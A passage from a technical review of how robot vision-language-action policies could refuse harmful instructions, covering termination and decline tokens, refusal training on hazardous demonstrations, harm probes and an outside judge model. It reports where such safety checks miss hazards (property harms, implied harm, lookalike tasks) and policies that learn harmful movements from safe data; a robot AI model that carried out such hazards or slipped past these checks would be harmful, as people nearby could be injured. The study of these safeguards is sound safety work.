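These errors do not average out, because every training example of a hold has the same label. A policy that learned the labels perfectly would repeat the same small movement in the same direction. A developer can't count on friction or the arm's controller to absorb such small commands. A more reliable fix is to have the software convert the bin that contains zero to exactly zero. The robot could then no longer make movements that fall within that bin, which are a fraction of a millimetre in these examples.

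Drift also depends on the starting point from which the software measures each movement. Yi and colleagues compared three conventions:

| Convention | Starting point for each movement | Effect on a hold |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | The gripper's position when the robot sends the command | The error adds up at every step |
| Relative | The gripper's position when the policy predicted the chunk | The error adds up once per chunk, but the bins may have to be wider |
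| Absolute | The robot's base | The error does not add up if the target stays in the same bin |

With absolute actions, which seem best suited to holding still, the right token depends on where the arm is, so the policy has to work out the arm's position before it can hold still. The best discrete policy also completed fewer simulated household tasks with absolute actions (47.0%) than with delta actions (51.6%) or relative ones (53.9%).

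### One stop against many holds

Suppose a policy gets each token right 98% of the time, independently of the others. A termination flag is then right 98% of the time, while all seven tokens of an OpenVLA-style hold are right 87% of the time ($0.98^7$). If the hold lasts 90 control steps, the chance that every token is right is about three in a million.

By this measure a hold is almost certain to fail, but it counts all wrong tokens equally. In the range from −26 to 40 mm, a token that misses by one bin puts the arm off by only 0.26 mm. If 2% of the tokens in that slot missed by one bin over 300 steps, equally often in each direction, the arm would typically end up about 0.6 mm off. A token that resumes the task, such as a 12 mm movement towards a bottle, endangers a hold much more.

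Policies can learn which bins are close together. Yi and colleagues compared the vectors that two trained policies used to score each bin. The most similar bin was a direct neighbour in 88% of cases for one policy and in all cases for the other. The similarity disappeared at a distance of about 45 bins. This makes small errors more plausible than large ones, although they did not measure how often each occurred.

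In a command slot, the same similarity could be a weakness, because neighbouring numbers can have opposite meanings, such as 0 for "terminate" and 1 for "continue". The PaLI-X version of RT-2 appears to use the same tokens for these flag values as for the two lowest movement bins, so any similarity it learned between those bins could carry over to the flag. A developer free to choose the values might use 0 and 200 instead.

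Some training methods give partial credit for near misses. For one of their policies, Yi and colleagues gave each neighbouring bin about 4.5% as much weight as the correct one. If a developer applied this rule to a flag with the values 0 and 1, even a policy that fitted its training targets perfectly would give "continue" a probability of about 4% when it should terminate. The flag needs an ordinary loss that gives weight only to the correct value.

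The gripper token also works more like a command than a distance. If it had a 2% chance of being wrong at each step, independently, the chance of at least one wrong command in 90 steps would be 84%. But bins have an advantage over continuous outputs. In the policies that Yi and colleagues tested, about 22% of gripper commands from discrete policies fell outside the values in the demonstrations, compared with 78% to 94% from continuous ones. A discrete policy is therefore more likely to keep a closed gripper fully closed.

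The way the software picks tokens can also affect a robot's success rate. *SCALE* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared always taking the most likely token with sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities. On the LIBERO tabletop tasks, sampling changed OpenVLA's success rate only from 75.7% to 76.7%, as one would expect if most wrong bins are close to the right ones. It lowered π0-FAST's success rate from 91.2% to 84.3%. π0-FAST compresses several steps into one string of tokens, so one wrong token can alter several steps. But sampling didn't lower its success rate on another benchmark, so the type of token can't be the whole explanation.

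*SCALE* samples more randomly when the model is less certain and adjusts how widely the model spreads its attention over the image. Together, these changes raised OpenVLA's success rate to 81.5%. Applying the sampling rule to a termination flag would make the choice most random when the policy was least sure whether to stop, so a developer who used such a method should exempt the flag.

A single mistaken termination makes RT-1 abandon the rest of the task, while holding by mistake for one control step delays it by a third of a second.

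### What order does

RT-2 and OpenVLA write their tokens one after another. Choi and colleagues express this as a product of probabilities, where $v$ is what the model sees, $I$ is the instruction and $a^{<k}$ are the tokens before token $k$:

$$p(a \mid v, I) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p\left(a^k \mid v, I, a^{<k}\right).$$

RT-2 outputs the termination flag first, so the seven movement tokens that follow all depend on it. A developer can train the policy to output an ordinary movement after "continue" and a backup hold after "terminate".

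With the flag last, the policy could take its own planned movement into account and stop if, for example, the next 12 mm would bring a knife to someone's hand. But the movement tokens would already be written, so the policy could not change them to a hold, and the software would have to wait for the whole string before moving the arm. Putting the flag first is better for refusing an instruction, as opposed to a particular movement.

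Bins are well suited to representing a choice between moving and holding. If half of the demonstrations in similar situations move the arm 20 mm and the other half hold, a continuous policy trained to minimize squared error will predict 10 mm and carry out the task at half speed, which is neither obedience nor refusal. A policy with bins can give each option a probability of 50% and pick one.

A policy that chooses each token separately can combine holding and moving in a way that no demonstration did. Suppose it predicts eight steps at once and gives holding a probability of 55% in each of the first four steps and 45% in each of the last four. If the software takes the most likely token at each step, the arm will hold for four steps and then move, even if every demonstration either moved throughout or held throughout.

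Yi and colleagues describe a similar case in a simulated fridge-closing task, where the arm could plausibly either keep moving for the whole chunk or move first and then hold. A policy that chooses each step's tokens independently can switch between these two behaviours.

To measure this kind of ambiguity, they counted the position tokens whose probabilities had at least two well-separated peaks. A policy that predicted everything in one pass averaged 3.0 such tokens in a 24-step chunk. A policy that revised its tokens averaged 4.9 with two passes, which was worse than no revision, but only 0.57 with ten passes and 0.22 with twenty.

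The same pattern appeared in task success. On RoboCasa's ordinary household tasks, the one-pass policy succeeded in 27.1% of episodes, the policy that predicted the steps in sequence in 42.8%, and the one that revised its tokens in 52.3%. Mixing would be more serious in a refusal, because a chunk that begins with a hold and ends with the forbidden movement may still do the harm.

Mixing can also happen within a single step. If the policy takes the arm values from "hold" and the gripper value from "put the bottle down", the arm stays still while the gripper opens and drops the bottle. Predicting the steps in sequence does not prevent this if the policy still chooses each step's seven values in parallel, as in the experiment by Yi and colleagues. In OpenVLA, by contrast, the gripper token can depend on the six arm tokens before it.

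A flag at the front of the chunk would solve both problems if every later token depended on it or if the software discarded those tokens after a stop. Discarding them is easier to guarantee and works even with a one-pass policy.

Yi and colleagues also improved the one-pass policy with classifier-free guidance, which raised its success rate to 49.2%. Guidance compares the policy's normal prediction with one made without the images and the instruction, and favours the tokens that this information makes more likely. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the guidance and $\varnothing$ stands for the missing information, the new probability of token $k$ is proportional to

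$$p(k \mid o)\left(\frac{p(k \mid o)}{p(k \mid \varnothing)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

Guidance could have a drastic effect on a termination flag. Suppose "terminate" is right in 1 of 40 steps overall, so its probability without any information is 0.025. If the images and instruction raise it to 0.30, guidance with $\lambda = 2$ raises it again, to 0.99. The policy would almost certainly stop, even though continuing was more than twice as likely before guidance. Developers should therefore test guidance separately on the stop token, even if it helps with movement tokens, or not apply it to the stop token at all.

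### Where a stop fits in later vocabularies

Newer discrete policies pack more movement into each token, which changes both what a hold looks like and where a stop could go.

| Vocabulary | Action tokens | What one token covers | Place for a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 256 | One dimension of one step | Before the first movement token |
| SpatialVLA | 8,194 | The position change, rotation or gripper command of one step | Before the 12 tokens of a four-step chunk |
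| π0-FAST | 2,048 | A pattern that can extend over the whole chunk | Before the compressed string |
| Learned codebooks | Varies | A pattern learned from data | Outside the codebook, before its first token |

*SpatialVLA* (Qu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reduces each step to three tokens, one each for change in position, rotation and the gripper. Position has 4,096 possible tokens, which combine 16 × 32 bins for direction with 8 for distance. Rotation has another 4,096, and the gripper has two.

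If the software converts each token to the middle of its bin, no token in this system leaves the gripper's position unchanged. A distance can't be negative, so the smallest distance bin starts at zero and its middle is above zero. The vocabulary has 512 tokens for this smallest distance, one for each direction, and a policy that always picked the same one would drift in that direction.

A third gripper token could mean "decline", but it would come after the position and rotation tokens, so a new token at the front of the chunk would be safer. The software would have to check for this token first, because SpatialVLA combines overlapping predictions for the same step, and the average of "decline" and a 12 mm movement has no meaning.

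The stop token would also need special treatment when a developer adapts the policy to another robot. Qu and colleagues fit new bins to each new robot's movements and set each new token's starting values by blending those of neighbouring old tokens. The stop token, which means "decline", has no neighbours on a grid of movements, so the developer should carry it over unchanged.

*FAST*, the method behind π0-FAST, goes further and compresses a whole chunk. It describes each dimension's movement over time as a sum of slow and fast waves, using the cosine transform that JPEG uses for images. It multiplies the size of each wave by ten and rounds it to a whole number. Then it lists the slowest waves first and merges common combinations of numbers into single tokens, so the number of tokens varies from chunk to chunk.

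A hold is simple to describe this way because a constant value needs only the slowest wave, and the zeros for all the others compress well. But the rounding can be coarser than in plain bins. In a 16-step chunk with a range from −26 to 40 mm and the usual scaling of the cosine transform, the error could reach about 0.41 mm per step, roughly three times the worst case for OpenVLA's bins.

FAST strings vary in length, so the software must detect where each one ends. An end-of-sequence token can mark that point, but it can't also serve as the signal to stop the task. If each chunk lasts one second, a 30-second task contains 30 of these tokens, and the robot should keep moving after the first 29. A refusal therefore needs a different token, and the software must respond to it by not requesting another chunk.

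Compressed strings can also be invalid. Yi and colleagues trained policies on FAST tokens and found that when a policy generated the tokens in sequence, nearly all its strings could be converted back into movement. For a policy that revised all its tokens together, the share during training was only 25% to 40%, and for a one-pass policy it was zero. Plain bins never have this problem, because every combination is a valid movement. If the software responded to an invalid string by holding still, an observer could mistake a formatting error for a refusal.

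Another group of methods learns the vocabulary. One network compresses movements into entries from a learned list, called a codebook, and another turns the entries back into movements. A developer can calculate which bin contains zero, but no formula gives the codebook entries for holding still. The only way to find them is to encode a motionless chunk, then decode the entries and check for movement. If the training data contained few holds, the decoded chunk might not be still.

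*FASTer* (2025) combines a codebook with a policy that generates tokens in blocks. A stop token would need its own position before the first block. Otherwise, the policy would choose it at the same time as the movement tokens in its block. *ActionPiece* (2026) describes another tokenizer, OAT, whose tokens run from coarse to fine. Cutting this sequence short would probably produce a rougher version of the movement, so here too it would not stop the robot.

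A developer who wants a clear place for a refusal loses little performance by staying with plain bins. In the RoboCasa tests by Yi and colleagues, the best policy with plain bins had a success rate of 53.9%, compared with 52.4%, 46.2% and 38.2% for three tokenizers more complex than bins.

### What a single "declined" leaves out

If the robot refuses to place a 7up can on a lit burner, one reserved token signals the planner to drop the request. The token does not convey why the robot refused, how serious the danger is, when the request would be harmless, or what the robot could do instead.

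Several category tokens, like those in the chat-model experiments, could indicate the reason for a refusal. A planner might alert a person after "danger to someone" and ask for permission after "not authorized". But using a separate token for every combination of four reasons, three levels of severity, five conditions and twenty alternatives would require 1,200 tokens, most of which would rarely appear in training.

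Separate slots would need far fewer values, and RT-2's format already has them. After a decline flag, the seven movement numbers have no purpose, so a developer could give them new meanings. If 2 means "decline", a refusal might read 2 1 200 3 14 128 128 127:

| Slot | Value | Meaning after "decline" |
|---|---|---|
| Termination flag | 2 | The robot will not carry out this instruction |
| First movement slot | 1 | Someone could get hurt |
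| Second movement slot | 200 | The danger is serious, on a scale from 0 to 255 |
| Third movement slot | 3 | The request is acceptable once the burner is off and cold |
| Fourth movement slot | 14 | The robot could put the can on the counter |

The remaining three slots would be unused. All seven together could encode $256^7$, or about 72 quadrillion, different messages without adding any tokens to the PaLI-X version of RT-2.

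But if the software treated the 2 as "continue", a severity of 200 would become a large displacement. Filling the slots with a hold is safer until the developer has tested the software.

Bins also suit severity better than reasons or alternatives, because only severity has a natural order. A policy that outputs a severity of 198 instead of 200 has made a harmless mistake. But if 14 means "put the can on the counter" and 15 means "put the can in the oven", an error of one bin could lead the planner to suggest something just as dangerous as the instruction the policy refused. The planner should therefore treat any alternative as a new instruction, which the policy may also refuse.

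A numerical code can express only what its designers listed in advance, however many slots it has. To remove that limit, the software could let RT-2 choose from its ordinary text vocabulary after it outputs "decline" and write a sentence of explanation. The text could not move the arm as long as the software had already stopped treating the output as movement. OpenVLA would need extra training to do this, because its robot training rewarded only action tokens.

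## Whether a refusal can be learned from harmful-instruction demonstrations

A robot that has a way to refuse must still learn when to use it. Ordinary robot recordings can't teach this, because they show only instructions that an operator carried out. Harmful-instruction demonstrations pair a harmful instruction and a scene with the response the robot should give instead of obeying. Two research groups have trained policies on such data, and hazardous behaviour fell sharply in both cases. Both groups taught continuous-action policies to move home or hold still, so neither result directly concerns a termination or decline token.

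### Making the data without staging harm

Demonstrating a refusal is safer than demonstrating harm because the robot stops before anything happens. Only the instruction and the scene have to look dangerous.

Chen and colleagues generated their examples in simulation. Given an unsafe instruction, such as "Place the phone onto the cooktop", a program plans the arm's path without a person steering the robot. The arm completes the harmless first part of the task, approaches the cooktop, and returns to its home position before the harm becomes nearly irreversible. For tests on a physical arm, the researchers used stand-ins, including a soft mannequin for a baby, an unlit cigarette and an unplugged power strip.

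In *RoboShackles*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with opening frames from DROID, a public collection of real robot recordings. A vision-language model described each recording and wrote an editing instruction, and an image editor carried it out. For example, the editor might replace a mug in the gripper with a kitchen knife and put a human hand where the mug was going. A video model then generated what would happen next. Reviewers checked every clip and discarded those with severe visual errors, impossible movements or unclear labels.

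This process produced 7,200 hazardous clips. The researchers used 6,000 for training, together with 6,000 unedited DROID demonstrations, and kept 1,200 for testing. Some clips show direct harm, such as a robot stabbing a hand. In others, the instruction sounds harmless but the scene makes it dangerous, such as turning on a tap over a full sink. For every hazardous training clip, the correct action is a no-op with all seven values set to zero.

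A developer can also change only the words, without changing the images. To test monitors and policies, Karne and Balaji had a language model write 15 harmful reasons for each of five kitchen tasks. Each reason came in an implied, a factual and a blunt version, with a harmless control of similar length. Two checks by language models removed 24 of the 75 reasons, for example because the harm needed an object that was not in the scene. The same method could supply training text for images that a developer already has.

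In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained on existing recordings paired with new instructions, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". They collected no new robot data for these instructions. In simulation, π0.5's success rate on instructions with such exclusions rose from 2.60% to 88.45%. This shows that new text can change which task a policy performs. However, the robot always had a permitted task to do, so the result does not show that new text can teach a policy to stop.

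### Refusal training on matched scenes

Without refusal examples, more training made policies more dangerous. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 safe demonstrations and tested each one early and late in training. When instructed to put something harmful in a drink, π0, a continuous-action policy, completed 0% of episodes early in training and 34% by the end, although it had never trained on a harmful instruction. It had learned the movement from harmless tasks and could use it to put a pill in a drink.

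The researchers then trained π0 and a smaller continuous-action policy, VLA-Adapter, with one refusal example for every safe demonstration.

| Simulated episodes | VLA-Adapter, safe data only | VLA-Adapter, with refusals | π0, safe data only | π0, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the safe task | 25% | 26% | 36% | 36% |
| Completed the hazardous task | 22% | 1% | 33% | 4% |
| Reached the point where harm is nearly irreversible | 44% | 3% | 61% | 6% |

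Success on safe tasks did not fall, so the policies still worked. The last row is the most informative because it rules out the possibility that the policies still attempted the harm but failed at the end.

It is less clear how the refusal-trained policies avoided the harm, because Chen and colleagues do not report how often they still approached the object. A policy that copied its training examples exactly would approach and then turn back. With only the current image as input, it could not distinguish an arm moving toward the cooktop from one moving away when both were 20 cm from it. A termination or decline token would avoid this ambiguity, because the correct token is the same in both cases.

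The pattern held on a physical arm running π0. Each of the five tasks had two safe instructions and one hazardous one, and the robot attempted each instruction 100 times.

| Task on the physical robot | Safe version completed, before and after refusal training | Hazardous version completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89%, 83% | 82%, 0% |
| Insert something into an outlet | 33%, 33% | 25%, 1% |
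| Discard a cigarette | 37%, 55% | 33%, 0% |
| Mix cleaners | 29%, 31% | 17%, 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42%, 35% | 41%, 0% |
| Average | 46.0%, 47.4% | 39.6%, 0.4% |

These figures cover only completed hazards. The researchers also labelled videos in which the arm began a hazardous movement and then stalled, but they do not report how many there were.

In simulation, most of the remaining failures came from a few tasks. Refusal training largely stopped the robot from putting objects into outlets or onto stoves and from pouring flammable liquids. It worked less well when the safe and hazardous versions of a task looked almost the same and needed almost the same movement, as in the baby task and the "food dining" task.

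Chen and colleagues do not give a failure rate for each pair, so a developer who looked only at their averages could miss high rates on particular tasks. The averages do allow a rough upper estimate. If all of π0's remaining failures in the ten-task main test came from two tasks, an average of 4% would mean that the policy completed those two hazards in 20% of episodes. The 6% in the last row of the simulation table would likewise mean 30%.

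The researchers conclude that refusal training works when a hazard has a distinctive appearance or wording, but not when it depends on the roles that objects and people play. The word "outlet" is a useful warning if the harmless instructions never mention outlets, but "baby" is less useful because a robot may hand a baby a toy but not a knife. In that case, the policy has to consider the object and the recipient together.

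On the physical arm, the refusal-trained policy never completed the hazardous baby task, so the weakness is not inevitable. But each task had only three instructions, so a policy could identify the hazardous task from a few words. Chen and colleagues report no test on a category of hazard missing from the refusal data, so their results do not establish whether a policy would refuse an unfamiliar one.

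### Learning to hold still from edited images

Yin and colleagues first tested 13 existing policies on their 1,200 hazardous test clips. Each policy received one image and an instruction, and its response counted as safe only if the first six action values all stayed below 0.01 in magnitude at every predicted step. Ten policies failed on every clip. OpenVLA, whose action format is the closest of the 13 to RT-2's, moved in 95.67% of cases.

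OpenVLA held still on 52 clips, but the test set contains no harmless clips for comparison, so these cases could reflect caution or just small predicted movements. A robot that never moved would get a perfect score on this measure.

The researchers then trained World Guidance (WoG), a continuous-action policy that predicts a compact representation of the near future and uses it to choose movements. One part of the training loss taught WoG to output the demonstrated action in safe clips and a no-op in hazardous ones. Another part compared its prediction with the future shown in the clip. If $c$ is the cosine similarity between the two, this part is

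$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \begin{cases} 1-c & \text{for a safe clip,} \\ \max(0,\; c-0.2) & \text{for a hazardous clip.} \end{cases}$$

The first line pulls the prediction towards what happens in an ordinary demonstration, and the second pushes it away from the generated future in which someone gets hurt. OpenVLA does not predict the future, so a developer could use only the no-op targets with it.

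After training, WoG's rate of unsafe movement fell from 98.92% to 9.67%. WoG switched from moving to holding still on 1,071 clips and did not switch the other way on any. The rate was lowest for threats to a hand (0.5%) and highest for falling objects (18.0%), where the policy has to anticipate what happens after the robot pushes something towards an edge.

Much of this improvement may instead come from the policy learning to recognize traces of editing. Every hazardous training image had gone through an image editor or video generator, while every safe image came from an untouched recording, so detecting edits would reduce the training loss and also work on the test clips. To rule this out, the researchers could add safe edited images, such as one in which the editor had replaced the mug with a cup of the same size.

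The test may also overstate the method's performance in another way, though by less. Yin and colleagues trained versions with six values for the threshold in the second line of the formula. The version with the value they used, 0.2, had the lowest unsafe rate on the same 1,200 clips that produced the main result.

Refusal training also lowered WoG's average success rate on standard simulated tasks for Google's robot, from 73.7% to 64.1% in scenes that match real ones and from 54.9% to 52.7% in more varied scenes. In the matched scenes, success at picking up a Coke can fell from 92.7% to 74.7%, while success at opening and closing drawers rose from 50.9% to 63.0%. On a second robot, average success fell from 46.9% to 43.8%, although the paper's appendix text describes a rise to 49.0%. These figures do not separate lost skill from mistaken refusals, because both count as failures.

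The no-op test also ignores the gripper, so an arm that stayed still while dropping a knife would pass. The test can't recognize a refusal token either. Suppose an RT-2-style policy outputs "terminate" followed by numbers for a 12 mm movement. The robot's software would discard the movement, but a test that reads only movement values would record an unsafe action. Anyone using these clips to test a termination or decline token has to check the token first and count movement only if the software would execute it.

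### When the training examples are too easy to recognize

Jang and colleagues show that a learned rule for stopping can be narrow. All six of their policies moved when given an empty instruction, so they trained one to hold still by replacing 15% of its instructions with text that named no task.

The training carried over, with some drift, to neutral sentences that the policy had not seen, such as "the coffee is hot". Success on ordinary tasks ranged from 91.5% to 95.0% across three training runs, compared with 92.5% without the replacements.

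The effect disappeared when an instruction looked like a real task. Given commands such as "open the refrigerator door" in a kitchen without a refrigerator, all three trained versions moved in every episode. They completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes, about as often as the version without the special training (63.5%).

None of the replacement instructions looked like a command, so a policy could fit the training data by learning to hold still unless the input looked like a task. This rule would not stop a harmful instruction such as "place the 7up can on the lit burner", which also looks like a task. The training data need to pair harmful commands, phrased like ordinary ones, with harmless commands that share most of their words. The paired instructions used to train navigation agents to output NOT-FOUND have this structure.

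A harmful-instruction dataset can contain several easy cues of this kind, and each calls for its own counterexamples:

| Easy cue | Counterexamples to add |
|---|---|
| The harmful instruction contains a word such as "burner" or "knife" | Harmless tasks with the same word, such as putting the can on a cold burner |
| The hazardous image contains traces of editing | Edited images of harmless scenes |
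| The refusal always comes at the first control step | Images from later in the harmful task, including some with an object in the gripper |
| The harmful instruction includes a reason | Harmless instructions with reasons of similar length |

The last row matters for OpenVLA-OFT, which failed whenever an instruction included a reason for the task. If only the harmful training examples included reasons, the policy might learn to refuse any instruction that contains one.

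### Whether harm is still readable after robot training

A policy can learn a refusal token more easily if its network already represents harmful and harmless instructions differently. Karne and Balaji looked for such a difference with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on blunt harmful instructions and harmless controls for some tasks, then tested them on a held-out task.

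Researchers probed two model families at three stages: the original language model, the vision-language model built on it, and the finished robot policy. Before robot training, the probes separated harmful instructions from harmless ones almost perfectly. Afterwards the separation was weaker in both families, especially when the harm was only implied, though π0.5 lost very little for explicitly harmful requests.

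These results do not show that robot training erased the information, because the network might store it in a form that a linear probe can't read or in layers the researchers did not examine. Both robot policies were also trained further on a small set of simulated tasks, so the study can't separate the effect of general robot training from that of this last stage.

The signal the probes found in the original models may also have partly reflected vocabulary, because a classifier that only counted words did nearly as well. The robot policy still receives those words, so training could teach it to output a refusal token in response to them, but it might then learn to detect particular words rather than harm.

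RT-2's mix of robot demonstrations and web data might help preserve what the model knew about danger. The developers of π0.5 also used web data, and in that policy the separation stayed strong for blunt harm but not for implied harm. Karne and Balaji suggest that robot training may also need to include data about safety. A developer of an RT-2-style model could supplement the demonstrations that end in a refusal token with written questions about the same scenes, such as "What could happen if the can goes on the burner?"

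### The case for leaving refusal to an outside check

If robot training weakens a policy's ability to recognize harm, a developer could have a model without robot training decide whether to refuse. The policy would then need no refusal token. Chen and colleagues tested this approach with Qwen3-VL-32B, a general vision-language model. It receives the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned action, and it returns a risk score, a decision and a brief reason. If the decision is against the action, the software makes the robot hold.

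| Type of hazard | Hazardous scenes the judge caught | Safe scenes it wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Personal injury | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 77% | 10% |

The judge missed every property hazard. For instance, it gave throwing away valuables a risk score of only 0.10 because it identified no harm. The refusal-trained policy on the physical arm never completed that task in 100 trials. However, the judge caught most threats of personal injury, a category in which refusal training left some failures. Each can catch hazards that the other misses, which is a reason to use both.

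The image mainly helped the judge avoid false alarms. In a separate comparison, the judge caught 91.6% of hazards from the text alone but wrongly blocked 25.0% of safe scenes. With both text and image, it caught 83.3% and wrongly blocked 13.8%.

The judge is also slow, taking about three seconds per decision, so a robot working at human speed would have to wait for it or might finish a short task before the judge decides. To limit the delay, Chen and colleagues query the judge once at the start and then about every 20 control steps. The policy could instead output a new decision as a token at every step, without calling a second model.

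Their table also measures the judge's decisions, not the robot's behaviour with the judge in control, so it can't be compared directly with the 1% and 4% rates of hazard completion after refusal training.

Checks that read only the instruction have more trouble with implied harm. Karne and Balaji adjusted several chat-message filters to robot instructions and tested them. At settings that wrongly flagged 1.4% to 2.8% of harmless instructions, the task was still completed with no warning in 50% to 90% of implied-harm episodes. At settings that wrongly flagged about 10%, this fell to between 13% and 62%, depending on the filter. People who read the same implied-harm requests recognized the harmful intent in 82% of them.

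Jang and colleagues tested an action-difference gate, a check that needs no second model. It compares the movements the policy predicts from the same image with the actual instruction and with an empty one. If the two predictions are nearly the same, the instruction has made little difference, and the software holds the arm still. The cut-off is based on how much the policy's predictions vary when only the random noise changes.

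For five of the six policies, the gate held the arm still in at least 96% of episodes with empty, vague or nonsense instructions, and it wrongly blocked at most 5% of ordinary tasks. For π0.5, it blocked 22% of ordinary tasks and let through 34% of episodes with the instruction "xxx".

The gate can detect a missing task but not a harmful one. "Put the can on the lit burner" can change the robot's first movement as much as "put the can on the counter", so the gate would have no basis for blocking it. Jang and colleagues did not test the gate on hazardous tasks. The gate also has to act early, because it would block nearly everything once the arm is under way. For one policy, 11.1% of prediction pairs for different tasks fell below the cut-off at the start, but 94.6% did by control step 75.

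An outside judge is still a strong alternative to a refusal token. A developer can replace the judge without retraining the policy, and the judge's software can send the planner both "declined" and a written reason. The token's main advantages are that it is faster and makes different mistakes, but these matter only if a policy can learn to use the token reliably.

### The comparison still missing

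Existing studies don't show which refusal output is easiest to learn, because they differ in their data, policies and targets. A brief literature search found no study that compared termination, a decline token and a hold as targets for one binned policy trained on the same harmful-instruction demonstrations. Liu and colleagues compared holding still with returning home, but they used a continuous-action policy and different training examples for each response. Song and colleagues trained a reject token, mostly for instructions that made no sense or could not be carried out.

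OpenVLA would be a practical starting point because its weights are public and it already uses bins. It would need an additional token at the front of each action, with the values "continue", "terminate" and "decline". The researchers would first train this version on ordinary demonstrations, with "terminate" at the end of each completed task, until it could end those tasks reliably. They would then make three copies and train each on the same harmful examples with a different target:

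| Copy | First token | Remaining seven tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | "terminate" | Hold |
| Decline | "decline" | Hold |
| Hold | "continue" | Hold |

Since only the first token differs, each copy would train on the same number of tokens, which would make any difference in results easier to interpret. The hold should keep the gripper in the state shown in each image. A fourth copy would receive the same amount of additional training, but only on safe demonstrations. The researchers could test it with and without an outside judge.

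*HazardArena*'s paired scenes could supply the examples, with one harmful example for every safe demonstration. The harmful images should come from every stage of the task up to the point where harm becomes nearly irreversible. The data should also include the counterexamples listed above, such as harmless tasks with a cold burner. The researchers should repeat the training at least three times, because the three runs by Jang and colleagues differed widely in how well the arm stayed in place.

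During the tests, the software should record the first token before it executes anything. "Terminate" and "decline" should both trigger the same scripted hold, so that any difference in harm could come only from how well the policy had learned to use each token. The planner would receive "finished" after "terminate" and "declined" after "decline". The copy trained to hold would run until the time limit.

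| Test | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Familiar hazards with new object positions | How often the policy refuses what it trained on |
| Each confusable pair, reported separately | Whether refusal depends on an obvious word or object |
| A hazard category left out of training | Whether refusal extends to new kinds of harm |
| Reworded requests with only implied harm | Whether refusal depends on blunt wording |
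| Matched safe scenes | How often the policy refuses a harmless task |
| Feasible and infeasible ordinary tasks | Whether the policy stops early or confuses "finished", "cannot" and "declined" |
| Takeover partway through a harmful task | Whether the policy can still refuse once the robot is moving |

The tests also need to measure how far the robot gets, because failing a task is not the same as refusing it. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight policies on instructions with false premises, such as references to missing objects. OpenVLA completed the original task 56.2 percentage points less often than with valid instructions. But when a policy succeeded with a valid instruction and then failed with the false premise, its arm often still approached the original target.

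Hou and colleagues measure this with a target approach ratio. They divide how much closer the gripper gets to the object from its starting position after the invalid instruction by how much closer it gets after the valid one. The ratio can't go above 1. If the gripper moves 30 cm closer to a power bank after a safe instruction and 24 cm closer after a hazardous one, the ratio is 0.8 and the robot has hardly refused, even if it later drops the power bank. The researchers calculate the ratio only for tasks that manipulate the same objects, and they diagnose failures only when the policy has succeeded at the valid task. The missing comparison should follow both rules, and should also count dropped objects and measure how far the arm drifts during a hold.

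About 550 hazardous episodes per copy would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 4% and 8% at the usual 5% significance level. *HazardArena*'s protocol has 150 hazardous episodes for each of ten tasks, or 1,500 in total. Episodes of the same task tend to have similar outcomes, so the researchers should account for the grouping of episodes by task in their analysis.

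If the termination and decline copies refused equally often, the decline token would be the better choice, because the planner could distinguish a refusal from a finished task. If the termination copy also began to abandon ordinary tasks, that would be another reason not to reuse the termination token. If the hold copy did best, that would suggest that the policy learns refusal better as a movement than as a command, and a developer could then add a separate way to report the refusal. If all three copies failed on the same confusable pairs, a different token would not help, and the next step would be to improve the training examples or the model's knowledge of harm.

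## False stops, forced stops and where to set the threshold

A policy that can end an episode at any control step could do so by mistake at each one, so an error rate that looks negligible for one decision may be too high for a whole task. A developer therefore has to decide how often the software checks the termination or decline token and how probable the token must be before the robot stops. These choices also affect how easily an attacker can force a stop.

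### How small errors add up

Let $f$ be the probability that the policy signals a stop at one control step of a harmless episode. The policy continues at that step with probability $1-f$. If the steps are independent, it continues through all $T$ steps with probability $(1-f)^T$, so the chance of at least one false stop is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^T.$$

With $f = 0.001$ and 100 steps, $P$ is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%. A policy that correctly continues at 99.9% of steps would therefore abort almost one harmless episode in ten. Over the 180 steps that OpenVLA takes in 30 seconds, $P$ rises to 16.5%. To keep $P$ at 1% over 100 steps, $f$ has to be about 0.0001.

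Task length matters when reading published error rates. Xiao and colleagues' puzzle-solving model stopped early in 3.2% of MiniBehavior puzzles. If each puzzle took ten moves, the chance of stopping early would be about 0.33% per move. The same chance at each control step would abort 28% of 100-step episodes.

Successive control steps are correlated, because their camera images are nearly identical and the instruction stays the same. A policy that mistakes a red cloth for a flame in one image will probably do so in the next. If the policy's outputs agreed at all 100 steps, the chance of a false stop would be 0.1%. However strong the correlation, the chance cannot exceed $fT$, which is 10% here. If the average rate is still 0.001 but each false signal has a 90% chance of recurring at the next step, the false signals cluster, and only about 1.1% of episodes contain any.

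Fewer episodes fail in that case, but trying again is less likely to help, because the cloth is still on the counter.

The chance of a stop also depends on how the software picks tokens. Suppose the policy gives "decline" a steady probability of 0.001. If the software samples from the probabilities, each step is a new draw and the 9.5% figure applies, but if it always takes the most likely token, the robot never stops. A developer can avoid random draws for the stop token by comparing its probability with a fixed threshold, even if the software samples the movement tokens.

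### Three rules for when to stop

The software could check the token only at the first control step, check it at every step, or wait for several stop signals in a row. The table compares these rules over 100 steps with $f = 0.001$. The third column assumes that a false signal has a 90% chance of recurring at the next step.

| Rule | False stops, independent steps | False stops, recurring errors | What the rule misses |
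|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 0.1% | 0.1% | Every hazard that appears later |
| Every step | 9.5% | 1.1% | Only hazards for which the policy never signals a stop |
| Three signals in a row | About 1 in 10 million | 0.9% | Brief hazards, and those on which the policy wavers |

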